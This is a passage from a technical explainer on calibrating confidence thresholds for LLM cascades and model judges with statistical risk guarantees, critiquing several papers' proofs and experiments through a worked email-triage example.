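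Labeling more calibration cases does not help. The rule accepts something in about 16% of calibration sets, whether each set has 500 cases or five million. A larger set only reduces the share of new cases that the pipeline accepts, because the threshold is usually just below the top few dozen calibration cases.

This example contradicts the theorem in *LEC*, as does the counterexample by Wang, Ye and colleagues. The theorem assumes only that the calibration and test cases are exchangeable, and the independent draws in this example are exchangeable. The theorem makes an exception for a pipeline that never accepts anything, but the pipeline in this example sometimes does.

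The error is in Appendix A.1, where the proof cites exchangeability to replace the next case's expected loss at λ̂ with the average expected loss over the calibration cases and the next case together. Exchangeability would justify this step if λ̂ depended on all n + 1 cases in the same way, but the rule fits λ̂ to the n calibration cases alone.

In the example, this step sets a positive number equal to a negative one. The next case's expected loss is positive, at 0.1 times its chance of acceptance. The calibration losses add up to −1 or less when the rule accepts something and to 0 when it does not, so the average over all n + 1 cases is negative. Conformal risk control avoids this by using λ′, which treats all the cases alike, and then relying on a loss that only falls as the threshold rises, a property that LEC's loss lacks.

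The experiments still achieved good averages because their scores helped separate right answers from wrong ones. But the guarantee now depends on the quality of the score, whereas under Geifman and El-Yaniv's method a bad score reduces coverage and the guarantee still holds.

No other rule can give an exact average guarantee on the error rate among accepted answers either, unless one has infinite data or assumes something about the score. If the score is random and 20% of answers are wrong, every pattern of right and wrong calibration answers can occur. Any rule that accepts something for at least some calibration sets will therefore sometimes accept answers, and a fifth of those will be wrong. Bai and Jin write more cautiously that such criteria "can be difficult to control" in finite samples without a model.

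A high-probability guarantee is possible because it limits how often a bad threshold is approved. With δ = 0.10, learn-then-test may approve a threshold in this example for at most 10% of calibration sets. In those cases, 20% of the accepted answers would still be wrong, but δ allows for this.

### What a larger margin costs

Angelopoulos and colleagues offer a general fix for losses that can rise or fall as the threshold gets stricter. They replace each case's loss with its worst value at any stricter threshold, then apply conformal risk control. This is useless for selective risk because the resulting rule never accepts anything. A right answer's loss becomes 0, since a stricter threshold would escalate it, so right answers can no longer offset the one extra error.

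Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, recognise that LEC's loss can rise or fall as the threshold changes, and claim only an asymptotic guarantee, one that holds in the limit of unlimited calibration data. Their theorem also requires that the share of accepted cases not shrink to zero in that limit. LEC's rule violates this condition in the random-score example.

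In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos replaces the missing step of the proof with a measure of stability, β. It compares the loss on each case at a threshold fitted without that case to the loss at a threshold fitted on all the cases. β is the average increase. For selective classification, the paper proves that one can take

β = 2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[K] / (n + 1)

where K is the largest number of places that the threshold moves in the ranked list of cases when one case drops out. If the error rate, computed down the ranking from the top, crosses α once and keeps rising, K is small. If it hovers around α, removing one case can move the threshold a long way.

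This result limits the expected loss to β, and turning it into a limit on selective risk requires dividing by the average coverage:

selective risk ≤ α + β / coverage

The paper states the limit as α + β, without the division, but the random-score example shows that the division is necessary. In that example, β and coverage both shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n, so α + β approaches 10% while selective risk stays at 20%.

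With a good score and substantial coverage, the correction can be small. Angelopoulos tested this on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90% on accepted images. The estimated β was 0.006, which corresponds to requiring a sum of about −6 in LEC's rule instead of −1. Accuracy was just under 90% without the correction and just over 90% with it. Learn-then-test with δ = 0.10 accepted fewer images, and its accuracy was well above the target and more variable. Angelopoulos estimated β by resampling the calibration data, and the paper does not prove that this estimate is reliable.

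Aldirawi and colleagues avoid estimating stability by fixing a list of m candidate thresholds. For independent cases and a loss with a range of 1, they prove that the expected loss exceeds its target by at most

√( ln(2m) / (2n) ) + 1 / ( 2√(2n · ln(2m)) )

With 100 candidates, this is 5.6 percentage points for 1,000 calibration cases and 1.8 for 10,000. With 200 candidates, the first figure rises only to 6.1. They also prove that for this rule an excess of order √(log m / n) is unavoidable in the worst case.

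For the email company's four thresholds and 500 cases, the limit on the excess is 5.7 points. For selective risk, this limit must again be divided by coverage, which at 60% coverage gives 9.4 points on top of the 10% target. Learn-then-test needs a much smaller margin at 0.85, where it would accept 22 errors in 300, an error rate 2.7 points below the target. The one-error margin is enough only when the loss moves in one direction.

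Both papers also say that running the rule with a stricter target removes the excess. The proof then needs a fallback that meets the stricter target. Accepting nothing does not qualify, because its loss is exactly 0 and the stricter target is below 0. The operator would have to know before calibration that some threshold beats the 10% target by a margin, but calibration was meant to establish whether such a threshold exists.

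Bai and Jin instead take a batch of new cases and compute the error rate among the accepted ones, counting it as zero if the pipeline accepts nothing. They prove that their method keeps the average of this rate at or below α for calibration sets of any finite size. This guarantee is easy to misread. A pipeline meets a 10% target even if it accepts nothing for half of all calibration sets and has a 20% error rate among accepted cases for the other half.

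### One threshold or many

An average guarantee suits an operator who recalibrates often enough for differences between calibration sets to average out. Under conformal risk control with the company's 5% per-query limit, the true accepted-error rate varies from one calibration set to another. If the scores have no ties, any score can serve as a threshold, and the model's base error rate is well above 5%, then the rate follows an exact Beta(25, 476) distribution across sets of 500 emails. Its mean is 5.0% and its standard deviation is 1.0 percentage point. The rate exceeds 5% for about 47% of calibration sets and exceeds 6% for about 15%.

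Aldirawi and colleagues tested standard conformal risk control on object detection with a non-monotonic loss. Its average risk was close to the 33% target, but the risk exceeded the target in about 48% of 3,000 random splits.

If the company labels 500 fresh emails every week and recalibrates, the good and bad weeks largely cancel out. With a steady flow of emails, the average rate over 52 weeks has a standard deviation of only 0.13 points, but this takes 26,000 labels a year. Recalibrating every week on the same 500 emails doesn't help, because it repeats the same draw.

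If the company calibrates in January and keeps the threshold until June, its error rate for those months depends on a single calibration sample. To hold the per-query rate under 5% with δ = 0.10, it can allow at most 18 accepted errors among the 500 calibration emails, compared with 24 under conformal risk control. That rules out a threshold of 0.85 and leaves 0.90, so coverage drops from 60% to 44%. In return, the chance of being over the limit for those months is at most 10%, instead of nearly half.

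If a provider calibrates thousands of pipelines for different customers under an average guarantee, its total error count will be close to the target, but nearly half of its customers may be over their own limit. If the contract promises each customer a maximum error rate, the provider needs a high-probability guarantee.

For selective risk, LEC's rule is a reasonable way to tune a threshold if the operator recalibrates often, the score ranks answers well and each threshold accepts hundreds of calibration cases. Even under these conditions, the rule lacks the guarantee that its theorem states. Learn-then-test is safer for a single threshold that has to last for months.

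## How is one guarantee carried across several models?

The email company has so far calibrated only its small model. It now wants the same guarantee, a selective risk of at most 10% with δ = 0.10, to cover every answer the pipeline accepts, including those from the large model that processes the escalated emails.

Testing each model separately on all 500 calibration emails would not give a guarantee for the whole pipeline. The large model only receives emails on which the small one had low confidence. These are probably harder than average, so the large model's error rate on all 500 emails would underestimate its error rate on the ones it receives.

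### One model at a time

Jung and colleagues calibrate the models in the order in which the pipeline uses them. With K models, the procedure is:

1. Choose the first model's threshold by fixed sequence testing on the whole calibration set, at level δ/K instead of δ.
2. Remove the calibration cases that the first model accepts at this threshold.
3. Choose the second model's threshold on the remaining cases, again at level δ/K and with the same risk target α.
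4. Continue in this way to the last model.

If no threshold passes for some model, that model accepts nothing and every case moves on.

The company has two models, so it tests each at level 0.05. The small model's thresholds of 0.95 and 0.90 still pass, and 0.85 still fails. At 0.90 the small model accepts 220 emails with 13 errors, which leaves 280 for the large model. Suppose the large model, at its own threshold of 0.90, accepts 150 of these with 8 errors. The p-value is 0.031, so this threshold passes. At 0.85 the large model would accept 200 with 17 errors, and the threshold would fail with a p-value of 0.28. The pipeline therefore accepts 370 of the 500 emails (74%, compared with 44% for the small model alone), and a clerk reads the other 130.

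It takes two short arguments to get from the separate models to the whole pipeline. Let Cᵢ be the share of all emails that model i accepts, and Rᵢ the error rate among those emails. At most one model accepts any given email, so the accepted errors per email add up to C₁R₁ + … + C_K·R_K. Dividing by the total coverage, C = C₁ + … + C_K, gives the selective risk of the pipeline:

R = (C₁/C) · R₁ + … + (C_K/C) · R_K

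The weights add up to 1, so R is a weighted average of the models' risks and cannot exceed the largest of them. If every model's true risk is at most 10%, so is the pipeline's. In the calibration data, the error rate is 5.9% for the small model, 5.3% for the large model, and 5.7% (21 errors in 370) for the pipeline.

The other argument limits the chance that any model gets a threshold whose risk is above α. Each model has at most a δ/K chance of getting one, so the chance that at least one model does is at most the sum, K · δ/K = δ. This rule, called the union bound, is also the basis of the Bonferroni correction. It holds even if a bad threshold at one model makes a bad threshold at the next more likely.

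Splitting δ requires fairly few extra calibration cases. With α = 10%, a threshold without errors must accept 29 calibration cases with two models and 33 with three, up from 22 with one. A bigger problem can be that each model leaves fewer calibration cases for the next. If the small model accepted 90% of the emails, only 50 of the 500 would remain for the large one.

The argument also depends on each model's own guarantee being valid. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) tested cascades of model judges on a dataset of summaries. When each judge used a conventional single-stage rule, the cascades met their target in only 64–76% of runs, below the guaranteed 90%. With the paper's own two-stage method, they met it in 91–95%. The paper attributes the shortfall to risk that does not change steadily with the threshold. Under fixed sequence testing with a preset list, that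 alone would reduce coverage without breaking the guarantee, so the cause may lie elsewhere in the single-stage rule. Whatever the cause, adding models did not repair guarantees that had already failed for each model separately.

### Using the same labels twice

The test of the large model treats the 280 remaining emails as independent draws from the emails the model will receive in use. But the company used labels to decide which emails remained. Jung and colleagues do not discuss this, so the analysis below is a derivation, not a published result.

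The dependence comes from the first threshold that failed, 0.85, which left the small model's threshold at 0.90. That threshold of 0.85 fails at level 0.05 only if the small model makes at least 22 errors on the 300 emails it accepts there. The model made 13 errors on emails scoring 0.90 or higher, so it must have made at least 9 on the 80 emails scoring between 0.85 and 0.90. All 80 are in the large model's calibration sample, so on average that sample contains more of the small model's errors than a fresh sample of escalated emails would.

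The large model's test becomes too strict, which is safe, if the two models tend to fail on the same emails, and too lenient if they tend to fail on different ones. It could become too lenient with judges that choose between two texts, because whenever two such judges disagree, exactly one is right. The proof by Jung and colleagues doesn't cover this distortion, but it is probably small, because it only involves cases between two neighbouring thresholds. The cascade they tested also met its target in 90.8% of runs, against a promised 90%.

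The company can avoid this problem by setting the small model's threshold on one sample and then drawing a second sample for the large model. Given the first sample, the small model's threshold is a fixed number, and the emails in the second sample that score below it are independent draws from the emails the large model will receive. The large model's test is therefore valid at level δ/2 whatever the first sample contained, and the union bound applies as before.

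Splitting the 500 emails in half would leave too little data to set a threshold for the small model. With 250 emails, a threshold of 0.95 would accept about 60, with 2 errors. The p-value would be 0.053, just too high, so the small model would accept nothing. A better option is to keep all 500 for the small model and collect new emails for the large one. The company can run the small model on the new emails, ignore those it accepts and label only the rest. It would need 280 new labels to match the original sample of 280 escalated emails.

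If the company can't get new labels, it can correct for reusing the old ones. The small model could have ended up with any of four thresholds, or none, so there are five possible versions of the large model's test. If the company runs whichever version it needs at level 0.05/5 = 0.01, the total chance of a false approval is still at most 0.05, by the union bound. The large model would then pass with at most 6 errors among its 150 accepted emails, so it would fail with the 8 errors in the example.

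### Setting both thresholds together

Calibrating one model at a time requires each model to meet the 10% target, although the company only cares about the average. The pair of thresholds that failed above, 0.90 for the small model and 0.85 for the large one, would accept 220 + 200 = 420 emails with 13 + 17 = 30 errors, or 7.1%. A single binomial test on these totals gives a p-value of about 0.027. If the company had fixed this pair in advance, it could use these thresholds and accept 84% of emails, because the small model's low error rate makes up for the large model's higher one. It would not need to split δ or use any labels twice.

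*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) calibrates two thresholds in this way for a judge, a model that checks other models' answers to factual questions. The judge first decides from memory whether an answer is correct. If its confidence is too low, the pipeline searches the web, adds the top three results to the prompt, and has the judge decide again. If its confidence is still too low, the pipeline abstains. The confidence score comes from the probabilities that the judge assigns to "True" and "False".

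For a fixed pair of thresholds, the Clopper–Pearson bound holds for the same reason as with one model, regardless of whether each accepted verdict came before or after the search.

But the program searches for a pair of thresholds rather than using a fixed one. It tries every combination of the scores in the calibration set and, among the pairs whose bound is below the target, keeps the one that accepts the most questions. With 1,000 calibration questions, there can be a million pairs, so the search needs a correction, as it does with a single threshold.

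Badshah and colleagues acknowledge this and also report a version with a Bonferroni correction. At δ = 0.05 and a million pairs, each test runs at level 0.00000005. With a 10% target, a pair that makes no errors would then have to accept 160 calibration questions to pass, instead of 29. The table shows coverage without and with the correction when Alibaba's Qwen3-8B judges answers from the same model on four sets of questions:

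| Target | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% → 1% | 2% → 0% | 87% → 0% | 4% → 0% |
| 15% | 91% → 64% | 24% → 0% | 100% → 93% | 49% → 0% |
| 20% | 100% → 93% | 82% → 5% | 100% → 100% | 74% → 30% |
| 25% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 80% | 100% → 100% | 96% → 72% |

The Bonferroni correction barely reduces the number of accepted questions when the target is well above the error rate at full coverage, but otherwise it eliminates nearly all of them. Badshah and colleagues argue that the correction is far too cautious because neighbouring pairs accept almost the same questions, and they use uncorrected thresholds for their main results. They support this choice by reporting that the average error rate over 100 random splits never exceeded the target. However, an average cannot show whether at least 95% of the thresholds met the target. On PopQA with a 10% target,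 the average error rate was 9%, and the rates typically varied by one or two percentage points between splits, so a fair number of splits may have exceeded the target. Part of that variation comes from measuring the error rate on a finite test set.

The corrected version still has an issue, because its thresholds come from the calibration scores. Badshah and colleagues suggest dividing δ by the square of the number of calibration questions, which fixes how many pairs the correction covers but not which ones. They also suggest listing the thresholds in advance, which does fix the pairs and would allow a much shorter list. With ten thresholds for each decision, there would be 100 pairs, and a pair without errors would need 73 accepted questions.

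The second decision greatly raised coverage. With a 20% target and no correction, the same judge accepted 5% of HotpotQA questions from memory alone and 74% with the search. Most of the gain on these questions came from the new prompt and a second threshold, rather than from the retrieved evidence, to which Badshah and colleagues attribute it. In their control experiment, which used the second prompt but left the space for search results empty, coverage was already 57%.

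### Testing pairs in order

Fixed sequence testing can make a joint search much less conservative than Bonferroni if we know whether raising one of the thresholds raises or lowers the risk. *Reliable LLM-Based Edge-Cloud-Expert Cascades for Telecom Knowledge Systems* (Hou, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for a pipeline that answers technical questions about telecommunications. A small model runs close to the user ("at the edge"), a larger one runs in the cloud, and a human expert answers the questions that neither model answers.

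Each model has two scores. One measures confidence in its answer, and the other measures how much its output varies across slightly different versions of the model or the prompt. Hou and colleagues treat high variation as a sign of missing knowledge. The pipeline accepts the small model's answer if its variation is below a limit ε and its confidence is above λ. If the variation is too high, the question goes to the cloud model, where the same two tests apply. If variation and confidence are both low, the question goes straight to the expert, on the reasoning that the small model isn't missing knowledge and the question itself is hard to settle.

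The risk is the share of all questions whose final answer differs from the expert's. The expert's answers count as right, so this is the accepted-error rate per query. With ε fixed, raising λ only moves questions from the models to the expert, so the risk cannot rise. Changing ε can raise or lower the risk, because it also moves questions between the two models.

Hou and colleagues list 5 values of ε and 100 values of λ in advance. For each ε, they run a fixed sequence of tests from the highest λ to the lowest, at level δ/5. This is the multi-start testing described earlier, with one start for each ε. The program then picks the cheapest of the approved (ε, λ) pairs.

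With δ = 0.05, each test runs at level 0.01, whereas Bonferroni over all 500 pairs would use 0.0001. Hou and colleagues used 100 calibration questions and a target error rate of 30%. Under the Hoeffding p-value they use, a pair passes with up to 14 errors at level 0.01 and up to 8 at level 0.0001. The exact binomial test also applies, since every answer either matches the expert's or does not, and it would allow up to 19 errors at level 0.01. Switching to it would raise the limit by 5 errors, nearly as much as the 6 gained from the ordering.

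The strictest thresholds cause no problems here, unlike with selective risk. At λ = 1 the pipeline accepts nothing, so there are no errors among the 100 questions and the first test passes easily.

Hou and colleagues tested the pipeline on TeleQnA, a set of 10,000 multiple-choice questions about telecommunications, with Qwen2 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. With 100 calibration questions, plain tuning missed the target, but both corrected methods met it. The five sequences had a lower average cost than Bonferroni, and the gap widened as the list of thresholds grew.

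The savings are hard to carry over to a real help desk. An answer cost 1.5 from the small model, 7 from the cloud model and 10 from the expert, so the expert cost less than 1.5 times as much as the cloud model, which is itself fairly small. The formula also counts only the cost of the final answer, so a question that passes through both models and ends with the expert costs 10 instead of 18.5. The target also allows wrong automatic answers to up to 30% of all questions.

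### Splitting the error budget

Models are simpler to combine when the guarantee covers the accepted-error rate per query. Each wrong answer comes from exactly one model, so the models' errors add up. If the company tolerates accepted errors on 5% of all emails, it can allow the small model 3% and the large one 2%. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a method called CompCRC on this idea. CompCRC splits the risk target among the models, whereas Jung and colleagues give every model the full target and split δ. CompCRC has no δ to split because its guarantee holds on average.

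CompCRC uses separate data for each step:

1. On construction data, it proposes several ways to share the budget among the models, each with its own thresholds.
2. On selection data, it picks the proposal with the lowest cost per unit of accuracy.
3. On certification data, it checks each model's share with the thresholds now fixed. If model k makes mₖ accepted errors on nₖ queries, it passes when (mₖ + 1)/(nₖ + 1) is at most its budget αₖ.
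4. If every model passes, the cascade goes into use. Otherwise a fallback policy replaces it.

The check in step 3 has the same one-error margin as conformal risk control, but it answers a yes-or-no question about fixed thresholds. This makes the proof short:

- Pool the next query with the n certification queries, and let S be the number of accepted errors by model k in the pool.
- Leave out any one query and run the check on the others. The check counts the missing query as an error, so it can pass only if S/(n + 1) is at most the budget.
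- If the check fails whichever query is left out, the cascade is never used and causes no loss. Otherwise, the average loss over the pool is at most S/(n + 1), which is within the budget.
- By exchangeability, the next query's expected loss equals this average.

Adding up the models' budgets then gives the guarantee for the cascade. Expected values add whether or not the models' errors are related, so a single set of queries could serve for all the checks, although CompCRC uses a separate certification set for each model.

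The experiments used three open models with 3, 9 and 14 billion parameters. For each of three benchmarks, CompCRC had 255 labelled questions for construction, 1,000 for selection and 1,020 for certification. The main comparison set the risk limit at 45%, so the guarantee allowed the pipeline to accept wrong answers to nearly half of all queries. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, the smallest model got only 25% of the test questions wrong, so a pipeline that accepted all its answers would also have met this limit.

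| Benchmark | CompCRC: errors | CompCRC: cost | 9B model alone: errors | 9B model alone: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 16.7% | 1.29 | 15.0% | 1.10 |
| GSM8K | 23.7% | 1.11 | 13.3% | 1.05 |
| HellaSwag | 35.0% | 1.11 | 30.7% | 1.07 |

The errors in the table are accepted wrong answers as a share of all queries, and the cost is relative to a simple routing baseline. On all three benchmarks, using the middle model for every query would have been both cheaper and more accurate than the cascade. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this, but they emphasise that CompCRC's error rate was 1.3 to 2.0 percentage points lower than that of a method that checks only the cascade's total risk. With 300 test questions per benchmark, that difference is four to six questions, which could easily be chance.

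Sun and colleagues chose a 45% budget for the comparison because both methods passed their checks there on all three benchmarks. The guarantee holds for a budget fixed before certification, and they note that it does not cover one chosen after seeing which budgets pass. The lowest budgets at which CompCRC passed were 35% on MMLU, 30% on GSM8K and 40% on HellaSwag.

A fixed division of the budget can also reject a cascade that meets the overall limit. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the three checks added up to 18.2%, within the 25% budget. But the cascade failed because the largest model's 3.12% exceeded its own allowance of 3.07%. Separate checks have the benefit of showing which model is responsible. An operator who only needs the overall guarantee would do better with a single check of the total.

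On MMLU, the chosen cascade's accepted errors made up about 40% of queries in the certification data but 17% in the test data. Sampling noise cannot explain a gap this large, so the two sets of questions probably violated the assumption of exchangeability. The test questions were easier, and the limit held. If the two sets had been swapped, a cascade certified at 17% could have had an error rate of 40%.

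### Accepting when only one answer is left

*Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) replaces the confidence threshold with a rule based on prediction sets. A prediction set is a list of possible answers built to include the right one with a chosen probability. The pipeline accepts an answer if it is the only one in the set, and escalates if the set contains several answers or none.

For multiple-choice questions, the program asks the model each question 16 times and counts how often each option comes up. The prediction set contains every option that reaches a minimum count. The program uses labelled questions to set this minimum, picking a count that the right option reaches at least 90% of the time if α = 10%. Suppose the counts for a new question are 10 for A, 4 for B, and 1 each for C and D. If the minimum is 8, the set contains only A, and the pipeline accepts it. If the minimum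 is 4, the set contains A and B, and the question goes to the larger model. A smaller α gives a lower minimum and larger sets, so more questions escalate.

Conformal prediction guarantees that each model's prediction sets miss the right answer on at most a share α of all questions, averaged over calibration sets. The pipeline accepts an answer only when it is the only one in the set, so if the accepted answer is wrong, the set missed the right one. Wrong answers accepted from each model therefore make up at most a share α of all questions. With K models the total is at most Kα, so an operator who wants at most 5% from two models can calibrate each at 2.5%.

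This limits the accepted-error rate per query. It constrains selective risk much less, because the misses may be concentrated among the questions that the pipeline accepts. That is likely, since a set with one option can miss the correct answer more easily than a set with three, and a set with every option cannot miss it. With α = 10%, a small Llama model accepted 22% of the questions in MedMCQA, a medical exam dataset. If all the permitted misses fell on those questions, 10 out of every 22 accepted answers would be wrong, a selective risk of 45%.

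Dou and colleagues show that the cascade's bound improves from Kα to α if, for each model, the sets miss on at most a share α of the questions that stop at that model. They acknowledge that this assumption does not follow from conformal prediction and regard their results as consistent with it, but some of the results are evidence against it. If the assumption held for every model, the cascade would miss on at most a share α of all questions. With α = 10%, a cascade of Gemma models missed on 12.8% of 9,830 MMLU test questions, too far above 10% to be explained by chance. An operator should therefore rely on the proven bound and calibrate each model at α/K.

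When even the last model's prediction set has several options, the pipeline returns the most frequent one instead of abstaining, and neither bound covers these questions. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options per question, the pipeline accepted none of the small Llama model's answers at α = 10%. The cascade's prediction sets always contained the right answer, but only 56% of the answers it returned were correct. To limit errors among all the answers that users receive, an operator would have to send the questions that still have several options to a person.

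## How well did a cascade of model judges keep its promise of agreement with humans?

Jung and colleagues designed their cascade to judge which of two texts people would prefer. Their example is someone with a million pairs of model outputs to compare. Asking people about every pair is impractical, and asking GPT-4 gives no assurance that people would agree with it. The study came out in July 2024 and appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. Its judges (Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo) are now obsolete, but later work on judging with guarantees builds on its method.

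### What the cascade promises

Each case is a query with two candidate responses. The label is the response that most human annotators preferred, and the judge makes an error when it picks the other one. The promise is a high-probability guarantee on selective risk under this definition of error.

Agreement in this sense is not the same as correctness. In one example from the paper, the question is who "Nicola Tesla" is. One response is "A great electrical engineer", and the other is a longer biography that calls Tesla "she". All the annotators and Mistral-7B preferred the biography, so this counts as a success.

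### Simulated Annotators

The number of pairs the cascade can judge depends on its confidence score. Jung and colleagues found that the usual scores were far too high for this task. Their explanation is that a judge can be as accurate as a typical human annotator and still overestimate how often it agrees with the majority. Researchers who use human annotators deal with this by asking several people and checking whether they agree.

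**Simulated Annotators** imitates that practice with a single model:

1. Take N human annotators, and for each one collect K pairs along with that person's choices.
2. Prompt the judge N times, each time with one person's K examples, and ask it to predict that person's choice on the new pair.
3. Average the N probabilities for each response. The judge picks the response with the higher average, and that average is the confidence score.

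Suppose N = 5 and the prompts assign probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.20 to response A. The judge picks A with a confidence of 0.74, the average, whereas a single prompt might have given 0.95.

The table compares this score, with K = N = 5, to the probability the model assigns to its answer and to the confidence it writes in its output. The first number in each cell is the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and agreement with people (lower is better). The second is the chance that a judgment people agree with gets a higher score than one they disagree with (0.5 is no better than chance). AlpacaEval contains responses from chat assistants, and TL;DR contains summaries of Reddit posts.

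| Judge and data | Answer probability | Stated confidence | Simulated Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, AlpacaEval | 0.217 / 0.642 | 0.215 / 0.550 | 0.095 / 0.723 |
| GPT-4, TL;DR | 0.196 / 0.731 | 0.194 / 0.548 | 0.039 / 0.755 |
| Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval | 0.374 / 0.457 | 0.414 / 0.490 | 0.075 / 0.632 |
| Mistral-7B, TL;DR | 0.306 / 0.613 | 0.335 / 0.578 | 0.103 / 0.654 |

The calibration error improves most, but coverage depends on the ranking. Gains in ranking over the answer probability are smaller, except for Mistral-7B on AlpacaEval.

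It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from simulating people. Jung and colleagues replaced the annotators' choices in the examples with coin flips. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4's calibration error still fell to 0.113 and its ranking score rose to 0.705, so most of the improvement there came from averaging over several prompts with examples. On TL;DR, coin flips also improved calibration but barely improved the ranking score (0.734), so the real choices helped there.

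Replacing each person's choices with the majority's choices worked almost as well as the full method. The simulated annotators then differ only in which examples they use. This version is useful for datasets with only one label per pair.

### The main results

Jung and colleagues ran the cascade on TL;DR, on 5,200 pairs from Chatbot Arena (conversations between real users and chatbots), and on Auto-J, a small benchmark for testing judges. They calibrated on 500 pairs (392 for Auto-J) with δ = 0.10, then measured agreement with humans on the test pairs. They repeated this for 1,000 random splits of each dataset and counted how often agreement reached the target.

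The table also shows GPT-4 alone with a plainly tuned threshold. "GPT-4's share" is the share of the cascade's judgments that came from GPT-4.

| Data and target | Cascade: coverage | Cascade: target met | GPT-4's share | Tuned GPT-4: coverage | Tuned GPT-4: target met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 43.5% | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Chatbot Arena, 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% | 17.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
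| Auto-J, 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% | 28.9% | 42.9% | 56.5% |

The cascade judged about as many pairs as the tuned GPT-4 threshold and met its target far more often. Its misses were small. Jung and colleagues report that agreement with humans in the worst of the 1,000 splits was 88.6% on TL;DR, 84.3% on Chatbot Arena and 79.3% on Auto-J.

Taking GPT-4's confidence at face value, with the threshold set to 0.85, worked much worse on Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 judged 95.2% of pairs and met the 85% target in 0.1% of splits.

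Coverage drops quickly as the target agreement with humans rises. On TL;DR, the cascade judged 96.0% of pairs at a 70% target, 77.9% at 80%, and 28.9% at 95%.

The tables lack an important comparison between the cascade and GPT-4 alone with a threshold chosen by the same tests. GPT-4 alone would not have to share δ or the calibration pairs with two weaker judges. Without this comparison, it is hard to say whether the cascade gains or loses coverage.

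### The margins look too small

Average agreement on TL;DR was 90.9%, against a target of 90%. That is surprisingly close, given that the method has to leave a safety margin and had only 500 calibration pairs.

At 55.7% coverage, the cascade judges about 279 of the 500. Going by the reported shares, Mistral-7B judges about 79 of them, GPT-3.5 another 79, and GPT-4 about 121. Each model's threshold has to pass at level δ/3, which allows at most 2 disagreements for Mistral-7B, 2 for GPT-3.5 and 5 for GPT-4, or 9 in 279 (3.2%) overall. The true rate should be somewhat higher, because the search favours thresholds that look good by luck. But under the binomial formula, the true rate would reach 9.1%, the average that Jung and colleagues report, for only about 7% of calibration sets.

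A second experiment on Chatbot Arena, with a target of 80% agreement, raises a similar question. GPT-4 judged every pair, agreed with humans 77.8% of the time on average, and reached the target in 13.9% of splits. A cascade averaged 80.2% and reached the target in 90.5% of splits. If both sets of results were roughly bell-shaped, the standard deviation was about 2 points for GPT-4 and 0.15 points for the cascade. The cascade should have varied more than GPT-4, because it judged fewer pairs and its thresholds changed with every calibration set.

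Jung and colleagues do not discuss these discrepancies. A calibration set larger than 500 or a more lenient test would explain the small margins, but the paper describes neither. The discrepancies do not affect the proof, but they make the success rates weak evidence for the procedure as described. An operator who follows it with 500 pairs should expect higher agreement and lower coverage than the paper reports.

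### Noise in the test set

The experiment measures agreement on a finite test set, so even if the figures were consistent, a success rate of 90.8% would not show that true agreement exceeded the target for 90.8% of thresholds. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* makes this point about its own success rates, which it treats as an empirical check.

Suppose the target is 90% agreement and the cascade judges 1,000 test pairs. A threshold with a true agreement of 91% will measure below 90% on about 12% of such test sets, and one with a true agreement of 89% will measure at least 90% on about 17%. Because a valid procedure picks thresholds that meet the target much more often than ones that miss it, sampling noise usually lowers the measured success rate.

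Suppose a procedure finds a threshold that meets the target for exactly 90% of calibration sets. If the cascade judges as many test pairs as calibration pairs, the measured success rate will be only about 82%. A measured rate slightly below 1 − δ is therefore not enough to refute a guarantee.

### What it costs

Jung and colleagues measure cost in fees for OpenAI's models. With five simulated annotators and a target of 85%, their cascade cost 2.85 times as much as having GPT-4 judge every Chatbot Arena pair once, because each model needs five prompts per pair. The 40% saving they claim is relative to prompting GPT-4 five times per pair as well, which costs five times as much as prompting it once.

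With N = 1, the cascade cost 0.655 and its coverage fell only from 63.2% to 60.9%. The four extra prompts therefore raised coverage by 2.3 percentage points but more than quadrupled the cost. Even with N = 1, the cascade saved nothing per judgment, because it judged 60.9% of pairs for 65.5% of the cost, or 1.08 per judged pair. However, its judgments were more reliable, agreeing with humans 85.2% of the time instead of 77.8%.

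The savings are much larger at a target of 80%:

| Chatbot Arena, 80% target | Agreement | Coverage | Target met | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, every pair | 77.8% | 100% | 13.9% | 1.000 |
| Cascade with GPT-4 (N = 1) | 80.2% | 77.6% | 90.5% | 0.215 |
| Cascade without GPT-4 | 80.3% | 68.3% | 90.8% | 0.126 |

The cascade without GPT-4 used Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8×7B, and GPT-3.5. It made up for its weaker judges by abstaining more often. Out of a million pairs, it would leave 317,000 undecided, compared with 224,000 for the cascade with GPT-4. The cost figures exclude paying people to judge those pairs, which could easily cost more than all the model fees.

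### When the majority is one person

The TL;DR data has several annotators per pair, but Chatbot Arena and Auto-J have only one. For those two datasets, the "majority" is a single person, so the guarantee only covers agreement with whoever labeled the pair.

If nine out of ten people prefer response A, a judge that picks A agrees with the majority but has only a 90% chance of agreeing with a randomly chosen annotator. If every pair were split this way, no judge could agree with single annotators more than 90% of the time, and one that agreed with them 85% of the time would agree with the majority about 94% of the time.

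When each pair has only one human label, the calibration test counts an error whenever the judge agrees with the majority of annotators but that pair's annotator does not. If the judge usually agrees with the majority, its agreement with them therefore tends to be higher than the guaranteed level. The extra errors also reduce coverage. Collecting several labels per pair fixes the coverage problem but requires more annotation.

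### Which pairs the cascade leaves out

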